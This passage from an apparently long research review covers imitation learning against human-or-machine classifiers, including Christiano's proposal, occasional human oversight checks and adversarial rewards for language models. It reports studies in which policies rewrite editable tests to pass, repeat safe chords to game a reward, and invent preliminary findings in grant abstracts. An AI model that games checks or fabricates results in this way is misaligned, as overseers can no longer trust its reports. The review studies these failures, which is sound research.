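2. If the classifier can still identify the policy, the human finds out why. They might play a few games and watch its guesses, or read the coefficients if it is a simple weighted sum.
3. The human plays for the highest score they can get while looking like the machine. Here, they stop collecting stars.
4. The trainer refits the classifier to the new games, and the process repeats.

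If the agent already scores 1,000 points, the classifier can no longer tell it apart from the human. If the agent scores only 600, the score is the main remaining difference, and the agent earns more reward by raising it. The human's choice of what to give up is also evidence about the goal. Recordings of ordinary play show that people collect both stars and points, but a player who gives up the stars and keeps the points shows that the stars are dispensable.

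Christiano assumes that the game settles into one of three outcomes. In the first, the classifier can't tell the human and the policy apart, so training has worked. In the second, the human can't do the task while looking like the policy. In the third, the policy can't look like the human.

### The intersection of human and machine abilities

Christiano says that the policy can learn whatever the "intersection" of the human and the machine can do. Call the task X. A classifier sorts the successful ways of doing X into a set H, which it labels human, and a set A, which it labels machine. The intersection can achieve X, relative to a type of classifier, if no classifier of that type can learn a sorting for which both of these statements are true:

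- The human can't learn to do X in any of the ways in A.
- The machine can't learn to do X in any of the ways in H.

To see why this condition is enough, suppose that the game has settled and the policy still fails at X. The human always succeeds, and by assumption the classifier can recognise success, so it labels failures as the machine's. The policy could therefore earn more by succeeding in one of the ways in H. Since it has stopped improving, it can't learn any of them. The human would also earn more by succeeding in one of the ways in A but doesn't, so the human can't do any of those. Together, these two facts mean that the intersection can't achieve X. So if the intersection can achieve X, training succeeds.

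If there is even one way of doing X that both the human and the machine can learn, the classifier has to put it in either H or A, and one of the two statements is then false.

In Christiano's example, a human can only walk and a machine can only crawl. Both can move, but they have no way of moving in common. The table adds two variations.

| Human can | Machine can | Classifier sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
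| Walk | Crawl | The whole movement | Training fails |
| Walk or crawl | Crawl | The whole movement | Human crawls, and the machine learns to crawl |
| Walk | Crawl | Only the start and end points | The machine learns to crawl |

The last row shows that a less observant classifier can enlarge the intersection. But such a classifier is also more likely to miss faults, so trainers can't simply use the weakest one available.

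The requirement applies at every level of a task. If a human and a machine plan a journey the same way but share no means of travel, the classifier can still tell them apart by how they travel.

The argument assumes that the policy finds any successful method within its abilities. But if the classifier tells human from machine so well that the reward is flat, the policy might never find a method that the human made an effort to demonstrate.

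### Playing only on occasional decisions

A person can't take part in every decision a machine makes, so Christiano proposes playing the game on only a few decisions, chosen after the policy has committed to an action. The system usually just carries out the action, but occasionally it pauses for the game first.

1. The human and the classifier study the situation without seeing the policy's action.
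2. The human questions the classifier to learn how it is likely to judge, with help from other AI systems if necessary.
3. The human chooses an action that serves the purpose and might pass for the machine's.
4. The classifier sees both actions and guesses which is which. A correct guess earns it 1 and costs the policy 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

The policy has to choose every action as if the game will take place, because it can't predict when it will. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which describes this kind of human oversight more generally, gives the example of consulting a person with a probability of 0.001%. At that rate, a system that made a million decisions a day would refer about ten of them to a person, who could spend hours on a decision that took the machine a second.

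Random selection also helps meet the condition that training and use involve the same mix of situations. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that if the learner can't predict which decisions will become training data, those decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano would also call in the human when another system suspects a mistake. Those extra cases are useful, but they aren't chosen at random, so the trainer would have to allow for this when estimating average performance.

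Checking a few decisions at random is a poor way to find rare disasters. At ten checks a day, a disaster that occurs once in 10,000 decisions would turn up only about once every 1,000 days.

### Four difficulties and Christiano's replies

The proposal depends on a classifier that can recognise success, which Christiano states as an assumption and doesn't try to prove. If some failures look like successes to the classifier, the policy can fail in those ways and still pass for the human, however much the human cooperates. Christiano's safety argument also depends on the classifier. Nothing in the game rewards consequences in the outside world, and, as in Cohen and Hutter's argument, a catastrophic action would give the machine away, but only if the classifier can recognise catastrophes.

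The human also has to understand the classifier well enough to know what to change. Christiano suggests giving the human detailed feedback for trial and error, using a classifier that people can read, or training the classifier to explain its judgements. He adds that the trainer can finalize the classifier before the human chooses a demonstration, if the classifier's learning method is good enough to anticipate what the human might do. The human then needs to study only that classifier, rather than everything a classifier might learn. Studying it is easy to imagine when it is a short list of coefficients, but much harder when it is a neural network that processes whole documents.

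Christiano concedes that the procedure takes a lot of human work. He suggests reducing it by playing the game rarely, and he expects stronger learners to need fewer rounds because they could work out where the game is heading without playing every step. He also notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks that current systems can manage and methods that those systems can copy.

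The intersection may also be too weak to be useful. Christiano answers that AI systems can help the human demonstrate. In a video game, the human might direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X". The human would choose the strategy, but the movements would look like a machine's. Alternatively, a program could start from the human's route through the game and search for a similar one that the classifier classifies as the machine's. But if that route only exploits a flaw in the classifier, the benefit may disappear the next time the classifier is refit.

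With AI help, people could also give demonstrations beyond their unaided ability. *Against mimicry* suggests that one system could handle basic movements while a person combines them into a complex task. A second system could learn from these demonstrations and then help with the next set, a process Christiano calls bootstrapping. He suspects that bootstrapping can make full use of the available AI abilities, with results that "can radically exceed human capabilities", but he calls this a big open question. He is less certain that it would work here than in an earlier proposal, in which a machine takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly.

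The argument that humans avoid catastrophic actions is weaker if the assistants make important choices that the human can't check, because those choices are no longer really the human's.

### What theory says about an unreachable demonstrator

Researchers call this problem misspecification, because the demonstrator's policy isn't among those available to the learner. More data or computing power can't remove it. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) analyses two methods of dealing with it.

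Their first method compares the available policies in pairs and selects the one that the most revealing tests find closest to the demonstrator. With high probability, for a discount of γ per step,

shortfall ≤ (3 / (1 − γ)) × d + sampling error,

where d is the smallest distance between the demonstrator and any available policy. The distance adds up the absolute differences in how often the two meet each pair of situation and action, so it runs from 0 to 2. For the robot that stacks blocks, d is 1.9. If we treat each attempt as a single step, the bound allows a shortfall of 5.7 on a utility that can't exceed 1. It therefore doesn't rule out a robot that always fails, which is one of the policies at that minimum distance.

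Comparing every pair of policies is impractical for neural networks, and an existing proof shows that no method can be efficient in every case. In the hardest tasks, finding a near-best policy requires a number of queries proportional to the number of candidate policies, which can be as large as 2^T for a task of T steps. For 30 steps, that is about a billion queries, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert how good any action is.

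Faster learning is possible if the learner's policies are flexible enough. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure this in the situations the demonstrator visits. For any current policy and any candidate reward, they compare the improvement that the best possible actions would bring with the improvement that the learner's own policies can achieve. The largest average gap between the two is the policy completeness error, κ. Their second method alternates between a classifier and a policy, as adversarial imitation does, and with unlimited demonstrations its shortfall is at most about

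κT + eT² + T√(log|R| / n),

where e is the error of the policy search, |R| is the number of candidate rewards and n is the number of rounds. Better searching reduces the second term and more rounds reduce the third, but κT remains. If κ is 0.001 in a task of 100 steps, that part of the bound is 0.1.

This is encouraging when the learner can get nearly the same results in a different way. But κ has to be small for every candidate reward, including those the demonstrator doesn't care about. In the video game, a candidate that rewarded only stars would make κ large, even if the agent could match the human's score. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues acknowledge that their condition doesn't account for whether a policy can recover from its own mistakes.

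To save time, some methods start practice from situations in the demonstrations, but this is wasteful if the policy can't reach those situations by itself. For example, a humanoid robot that starts beside the rim might learn to put a basketball through the hoop, yet be unable to jump that high, so it would do better to practise a layup.

In one simulated test, a barrier stopped a four-legged robot from following the expert's route through a maze. Of the methods that learned through practice, only the one that started from situations on an achievable route solved the maze. Similar starting points also sped up learning when the learner's limbs and joints differed from the expert's. The starting points in these tests came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which a trainer would not normally have, so the tests don't show how to find achievable examples in practice.

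*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2023) proves another guarantee, which holds for any set of policies but requires that an expert label situations during training and that the learner can sample a wide range of situations. Viano and colleagues cite a 2026 proof that with recordings alone, the error must also depend on how well the recordings cover the situations that matter.

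### Demonstrators that adapt to the learner

Researchers have tried cooperating demonstrators, mostly with a program in the human's role. In 2012, He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, replaced a perfect demonstrator with a coach that sometimes shows an easier action. The coach picks the action with the highest value of

λ · (the policy's score for the action) − (the action's loss).

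Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a policy score of 0.1, while an easier one has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. The coach shows the easier action when λ is 1 and the best one when λ is 0.2. The trainer lowers λ over time, so the coach gradually shifts toward showing the best action. He et al. tested this on three classification datasets in which the policy had to decide which measurements to acquire, each at a cost. In almost all settings, coaching achieved a better balance of accuracy and cost than DAgger, but the policy still performed far worse than the perfect demonstrator. The method requires the loss of every action, so it can't be used when the true utility is unobserved.

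*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to Christiano's idea. Its method trains a teacher by reinforcement learning and subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever a student with less information would act differently. In one task, the direct route to a goal runs through a maze of safe squares and lava, which look the same to the student. A teacher trained without the penalty walks through the maze, and students who copy it fail. With the penalty, the teacher walks around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test.

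The benefit was smaller in a harder task, where a drone had to avoid obstacles that only the teacher could sense directly. The student succeeded in 46% of flights with the penalty and 38% without it. With only three training runs each, that difference could be due to chance. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight so the student could see the obstacles ahead.

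*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls a teacher "inimitable" if, like the doctor who could see the patients, it uses information the student lacks. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) keeps the teacher imitable by limiting what it can use. Two networks translate the teacher's and the student's observations into a common form, and training makes translations from the same moment similar, which tends to remove information that only the teacher has. The teacher then learns the task from the common form alone.

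In the "corners" task, the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher can see which. An ordinary teacher goes straight to the goal, so its demonstrations contain no examples of searching. The table gives the students' success rates on this and two other navigation tasks.

| Method | Corners | Obstacles with a narrow view | 3D navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
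| Messikommer and colleagues' penalty | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Student trained on the true reward | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Success in the corners task depended on hiding the goal's location from the teacher's policy. When Mammadov and colleagues also let the reward influence the translation, the teacher still succeeded every time, but the student's success rate fell to 28%. These teachers learned from a known reward, and the last row of the table shows that in two of the three tasks the student could have learned just as well from that reward without a teacher.

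People have also adapted their demonstrations to a machine's limits. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), 15 people demonstrated two tasks with a hand-held copy of a robot's gripper. One model estimated the command that would move the robot from each position to the next, and another predicted where that command would take it. A large gap between the predicted and demonstrated positions meant that the robot couldn't follow the movement. The handle vibrated when people moved too fast or went outside the robot's range, and a colour-coded display afterwards showed which parts to change. Imitation performance was more than 3.2 times as high with this feedback as without it. *FeasibleCap* (2026) cites a larger effect for ARMADA, which shows the demonstrator a virtual robot through a headset. A robot could replay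 71.1% of the demonstrations made with ARMADA's feedback, compared with 1.3% of those made without it.

These experiments show strong results for human-machine cooperation, but none asked a person to pass for the machine in front of a human-or-machine classifier. The robotics systems instead show people what the robot can physically do. That is safer early in training, when a classifier would only show how the policy currently behaves, and a person imitating an untrained policy would copy its mistakes. But a player can't learn to ignore the stars from a model of the robot's movements. A classifier could reveal that kind of difference, as long as the person waits until the policy stops improving before deciding what to give up.

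## How far the classifier's reward captures success in language models

If a classifier can't distinguish a policy from the demonstrator, the policy should succeed about as often as the demonstrator, but only if the classifier can recognise success. To test whether real classifiers can, researchers use tasks with an automatic checker. During training, they reward the policy only for resembling the demonstrations, and afterwards they use the checker to count its correct answers.

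In the simplest of these tasks, an ideal classifier would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the checker does. Suppose a question has one right answer, which the demonstrator always gives and the policy gives with probability q. The ideal classifier scores the right answer 1/(1 + q) and every wrong answer 0. The right answer's score falls towards 1/2 as the policy improves, but always stays above a wrong answer's. If there are several right answers, wrong ones still score 0, though a right answer that the demonstrator rarely gives may score little more. Real classifiers do worse because they have to identify which answers are wrong, which can be as hard as answering the question.

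### A critic that reasons and compares

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov train language models with a method called RARO. One model serves as both the policy and the classifier, which they call the critic. The policy reasons about a question and then answers it. The critic reads the question, the policy's answer and the expert's answer, but not the policy's reasoning. It writes its own reasoning, then picks one of the answers or declares a tie.

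On the mathematics tasks, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie, so it should declare a tie unless it assigns more than 55% probability to one answer being the expert's. The policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Ties matter because a good policy often gives the same answer as the expert. Without them, the critic would have to guess in those cases, and the policy would get 0 or 1 at random for a right answer. In one run on mathematics problems, the critic came to declare ties about 70% of the time. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of earlier ones, which helps it continue to detect old faults.

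The experiments covered three tasks. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each poem and judged whether the policy's poems were better than the originals.

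| Task | Parameters | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the original | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

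RARO achieved 94% of the checker's improvement on Countdown but only 55–60% on DeepMath. This is probably because a line of arithmetic is enough to check a Countdown answer, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again.

Fine-tuning is a fairly weak baseline here because the demonstrations give the model no reasoning to copy. The strongest alternative that didn't use a checker was to reward reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, which reached 49.3% on DeepMath with 7 billion parameters. On Countdown, most of RARO's lead came from longer reasoning. RARO solved 33.1% of the puzzles with a limit of 256 tokens, fewer than the fine-tuned model, but 61.3% with 4,096 tokens. In one example, it tried 19 combinations of the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6 before it found 48/(19 − (11 + 6)).

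The critic can also choose between the policy's own answers. In a knockout tournament among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. A critic that recognised only the expert's style would not have improved accuracy in this way. The same procedure left the win rate for poetry at 25.0%, so there is less evidence that the poetry critic had learned how GPT-5 judges poems.

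On the mathematics tasks, however, the critic was instructed to identify which of the two answers was correct, so it did not have to infer the whole goal from examples. A pure human-or-machine classifier would not have this information.

Because the policy and critic share their parameters, training the model to judge answers may also directly improve the answers it gives. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge actions, but don't use its judgements as a reward for the policy. They pair each expert action with an alternative from the untrained policy and reward the model for picking the expert's. They tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. The models scored 5.85 points higher on average when their training included this step than when they were trained by imitation alone.

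### Why a classifier alone failed on bug fixes

Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the classifier's reward alone. The policy learned to make small edits like the human ones, but its accuracy at fixing bugs did not improve. They suggest that the size of an edit is easy to observe in a demonstration, while correctness is only implicit. Their classifier was a language model the same size as the policy, with an extra layer that outputs a score. It took the problem, the faulty program and one proposed fix as input, and scored the fix without reasoning.

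The difference between the classifiers may explain the difference in results, although neither group tested this directly. A fix can look right and still fail on one unusual input. A classifier that scores a fix immediately has little chance to trace what the program does, whereas RARO's critic can work through a calculation and has the expert's answer for comparison.

Cai and colleagues removed one part of RARO at a time on DeepMath, using the smallest model.

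| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Critic and policy as separate models | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No store of old comparisons | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the two smallest losses could easily be due to chance. Without reasoning, the method did no better than fine-tuning, which fits the proposed explanation. But the critic labelled every comparison a tie, so all the policy's answers earned the same reward. Damani and colleagues' classifier had no tie option, and it learned to detect some differences. The test therefore confirms that RARO needs a critic that reasons, but it doesn't show that other classifiers need to reason.

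Without the store of old comparisons, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually defaulted to declaring ties. The full method was stable on mathematics but not on poetry, where the rewards of both the policy and the critic rose and fell repeatedly.

### Larger classifiers and longer training

More recent experiments by Bou and colleagues suggest that the classifier doesn't have to reason. Their classifier is a language model that reads one answer at a time and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for the policy's. The probability it gives to A is the policy's only reward, apart from a requirement to follow the answer format. They varied the classifier's size separately from the policy's.

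| Task | Policy's parameters | Fine-tuning | Classifier of equal size | Larger classifier | Checker as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6 billion | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4 billion) | 93.8% |
| Countdown with editable tests | 1.7 billion | 44.9% | 71.8% | 87.8% (32 billion) | 85.8% |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 8 billion | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32 billion) | 67.9% |

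The Countdown figures are average scores in which a well-formed wrong answer counts as 20%. The policies trained on a classifier also had more training steps than those trained on the checker, and each result is the best score during training. Their small leads on multiplication and Countdown are therefore better read as ties. Even so, policies trained on a classifier that never reasons matched those trained on a true checker.

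Several differences could explain why Damani and colleagues found so little improvement. Their policies made one pass through the data, about 170 steps on bug fixing and fewer than 120 on their own version of Countdown, where the classifier alone didn't help much either. Bou and colleagues' largest Countdown classifier needed 4,000 steps to overtake the checker, and its policy had by then trained on about 17 times as many prompts. They also simplified the classifier's task by giving it only the arithmetic expression and whether the policy had changed the tests, and by stating the rules of the puzzle in its instructions.

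A policy can also fail to improve because of its own training settings, even when the reward is useful, so its failure is weak evidence that the classifier can't recognise success. *TAD* trains a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to put objects on a plate, using recordings from a stronger model. An early classifier separated the two models' behaviour with 99.8% accuracy, but the policy succeeded only about a quarter of the time. Success stayed at 26.2% with a different classifier and a low learning rate for the policy. It reached 68.8% with that same classifier design and a learning rate 25 times as high, and more policy updates per batch later brought it to 76.6%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not account for the whole difference.

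That classifier received the positions of the robot's eight joints but no information about the object. The best policy put the object on the plate in 76.6% of attempts, but the object was still there at the end in only 58.6%. In one recorded attempt with an earlier version, the robot placed the object correctly and then took it off the plate.

Bou and colleagues suggest that training against a classifier works like a curriculum. The classifier first uses superficial features such as length and wording. Once the policy learns to match these, the classifier has to rely on deeper differences. Żołna and colleagues found the opposite order with robot arms, perhaps because a language model can change its wording but a robot can't change the lighting of a room. To keep the classifier from outperforming the policy by too much, Bou and colleagues skip most of its updates while its accuracy is above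 a threshold.

The chemistry task shows one advantage a classifier can have over a checker. If all eight of the policy's answers to a question are wrong, a checker gives each of them 0 and GRPO has no signal to train on. A classifier can still score some wrong answers above others, and Bou and colleagues found that answers closer to the right formula tended to score higher. But ordinary fine-tuning beat both kinds of reward on this task, so adversarial training is not worth using when a model can learn to produce the answer without much reasoning.

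Bou and colleagues also tried two tasks without a checker. In one, they prompted the policy for a research abstract without naming a field, and all the reference abstracts were biomedical. With a refitted classifier, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical, and they ended about as varied as they started. For comparison, they used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each time told it the field and showed it a real abstract. With this judge, the policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters.

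The other task was to write the abstract of a medical research grant from its title. A policy with 32 billion parameters learned to do this by training against a classifier with 235 billion. People who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD read a real and a generated abstract and tried to identify the generated one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for the trained policy, compared with 44% for the model before training and 21–37% for three leading commercial models. A panel of five language models was wrong 35% of the time about the trained policy and at most 4% about the others.

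These rates measure how closely the abstracts resemble real ones, not the quality of the science. Later in training, the abstracts more often described preliminary findings that supported the proposed experiments. The policy was given only a title, so it must have invented those findings. Real abstracts describe findings because the applicants have done the work. A classifier that can't check whether the work was done rewards a convincing invention as much as a real result.

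### Multiplying a correctness check by the classifier's score

If a task has an imperfect checker, the trainer can use it together with the classifier. Damani and colleagues call their version VARL. An answer that fails the check earns 0, and one that passes earns the classifier's score D. The average reward is then

(share of answers that pass) × (average D of the passing answers).

The classifier is trained only on answers that pass the check. Because the check already covers correctness, the classifier only has to learn how human fixes differ from the policy's working ones.

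Using D as the score instead of the log-odds matters here because it gives every passing answer a positive reward, while a failed fix gets 0. If a working fix looks machine-written and has a D of 0.1, its log-odds are −2.2, so a log-odds score would give the policy less reward for passing the check than for failing it.

A simpler option is to add the two rewards, but this works badly when the policy can cheat the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers that rewrite the tests always pass, and that the classifier recognises them and gives them a D of 0.02. An honest attempt passes 20% of the time and has a D of 0.5.

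| | Chance of passing | D | Average sum | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the tests | 100% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Honest attempt | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Under the sum, cheating earns more reward than honest attempts until those attempts pass more than 52% of the time, and a policy that cheats from the start may never reach that rate. Under the product, honest attempts earn more once they pass more than 4% of the time.

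Damani and colleagues compared the sum and the product on two tasks. The choice made little difference for bug fixes. On Countdown with editable tests, where cheating is easy to learn and detect, the product did much better. True accuracy rose from about 20% to 60%, close to what a policy achieved when its reward came from tests it couldn't edit. The cheating rate was 1%, but had stayed above 96% with the KL penalties. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell back. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating was common, the classifier learned to recognise it as the policy's.

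The result is surprising because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated, and exact imitation would reproduce that rate. If only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal classifier scores cheating at 0.91 and honest answers at 0.48, which would encourage the policy to cheat more. The classifier was evidently not ideal. Half of its machine examples came from earlier stages of training, so it may have continued to associate cheating with the policy. Training was also short, and the cheating rate might have risen again if it had continued. Damani and colleagues do not claim that their method always prevents cheating, and it would be wise to remove demonstrations that cheat.

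### Full stories and summaries

For stories, VARL uses a language model as its check. Damani and colleagues used 25,000 stories that people wrote in response to Reddit prompts. A policy's story passed if Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, rated it above the human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, while the classifier alone raised it only slightly.

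Training on the judge's verdict alone produced a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but the stories became alike. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. VARL stayed much closer to the human mix of styles, because overusing a style helps the classifier identify the policy.

The classifier in these experiments read a summary of each story instead of the full text. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter as the two models reacted to each other, and their win rate with the training judge was lower.

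Besides removing length, the summaries added Gemini's opinions of the stories. Gemini wrote them under five headings, and its instructions asked it to judge such things as whether the plot had holes, how well the characters developed and whether the story was original. The classifier therefore learned from human stories as Gemini had assessed them. Some of the improvement may come from those assessments rather than from removing length, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Summaries that described the plot and style without judging them would be a fairer test of what the classifier learns from people.

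### Musical accompaniment

Adding a classifier's reward to another reward can work when the two penalize different faults. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. One reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody. Policies trained on it without a classifier repeated a few safe chords, even though the training included KL and repetition penalties. Wu and colleagues added −log(1 − D) from a classifier that received only the chords. The classifier's reward was then low for repetitive chords, which didn't resemble real accompaniments, and the original reward was low for varied chords that ignored the melody.

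In simulations, removing the classifier while keeping everything else the same made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems and gave the one with the classifier the highest average rating for fit, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning was statistically significant for speed and control. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". However, that system had also trained on less data and without a bonus for variety, so the musicians' ratings can't be credited to the classifier alone.

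### Where the demonstrations and verdicts come from

Most of the clear successes used demonstrations that were almost certainly right. Cai and colleagues discarded the Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 couldn't solve. Bou and colleagues took their Countdown solutions from GPT-5.5 and kept only those that passed the checker. The policy never received the checker's results, but those results determined which solutions it was trained to imitate. In fields without a checker, nobody can filter out experts' mistakes this way.

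| Task | Source of the demonstrations | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | GPT-5, GPT-5.5 or o4-mini | Checker |
| DeepMath, multiplication, formulas | Known right answers | Checker |
| Bug fixes | People | Tests |
| Poems and stories | People | A language model's preference |
| Grant abstracts | People | Experts and language models guessing the source |

Success was usually harder to measure when people wrote the demonstrations. A language model's preference for a poem or story may reflect its own taste, and GPT-5 both wrote the prompts for the poems and judged them. Bug fixing is the only task in the table that combines human demonstrations with an objective measure, and it is also the task on which the classifier alone failed to improve accuracy.

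The models were small by current standards. Cai and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and Damani and colleagues none above 8 billion. Larger policies might be better at exploiting a classifier, though larger classifiers might also be harder to exploit. Bou and colleagues found that performance rose with the size of the classifier, but they did not try human bug fixes, so it is unclear whether a larger classifier and longer training would succeed on those.
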